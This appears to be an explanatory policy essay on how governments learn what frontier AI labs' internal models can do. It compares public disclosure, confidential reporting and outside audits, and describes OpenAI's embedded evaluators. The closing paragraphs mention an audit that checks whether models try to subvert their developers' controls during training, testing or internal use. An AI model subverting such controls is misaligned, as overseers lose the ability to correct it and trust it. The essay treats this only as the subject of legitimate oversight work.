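Some members of Congress, including the two who responded to Mills's report, called for action. In response to a concrete technical threat, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and the government joined large technology companies in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, thezvi treats this partly as a lesson about AI, though he was still waiting for the facts to become clearer.

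None of these responses addressed the growth rate that METR had measured. As in June, agencies acted on what models could do to particular systems, and politicians argued over regulation. That counts against the premise that officials would use reports about the pace of AI progress. But the test was short, and it fell between an election and the first sitting of a new Congress. Wiblin expects an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67, and 290 in the House. He sees signs of that much support for mandatory incident reports to Congress, but doesn't mention similar support for reports on capability.

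### Public disclosure, confidential reports and outside audits

The three main ways of telling governments about internal models leave different people better informed.

| Route | What officials learn | What legislators and the public learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes figures | The company's own numbers | The same numbers | Nobody outside can check them |
| Company reports to government in confidence | More detail, if the law asks for it | Nothing, unless officials publish a summary | Few readers, and little checking without testers |
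| Outside auditor works inside the company | A checked conclusion, usually with redactions | The same conclusion | The auditor answers only the questions in its terms |

Published facts reach more people than confidential ones. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and the Navier–Stokes result from an unreleased OpenAI model. He could not have used these facts if the companies had disclosed them only in confidential filings.

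Confidential reports could leave the public worse informed than before. If officials learn that a model is dangerous and ask the company to hold it back, the release lag grows and the trend line for public models flattens. A thirty-day review of every model would lower that line once, by about 1.2 points if it rises 15 points a year, and companies could fit much of the review into the months they already spend on testing. But if officials took longer to review each stronger model, the growing delays would give people without clearance more reason to think, wrongly, that AI had stalled.

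Outside audits are the best way to address governments' doubts about what developers tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the general case that policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check what developers promise. An audit can also protect secrets, since the auditor can publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Legislators could get the remaining details by subpoenaing the unredacted report, as Kelsey Piper suggested in Anthropic's case.

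However, the audits that OpenAI agreed to in November don't cover the pace of progress. OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits of its access. The team's task is to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls in training, in tests or during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice.

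The terms are fairly strong on redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the removal affects its conclusions. The terms are weaker on what employees tell Apollo, which it can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. thezvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

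Apollo's team will see unreleased models and intermediate versions from training, so it will have much of the access needed to judge how far OpenAI's internal models lead its public ones. Answering that question would take little more than running a fixed set of tests on both. Unless the terms include it, six outsiders could spend four months with OpenAI's unreleased models and publish nothing about how quickly those models are improving.
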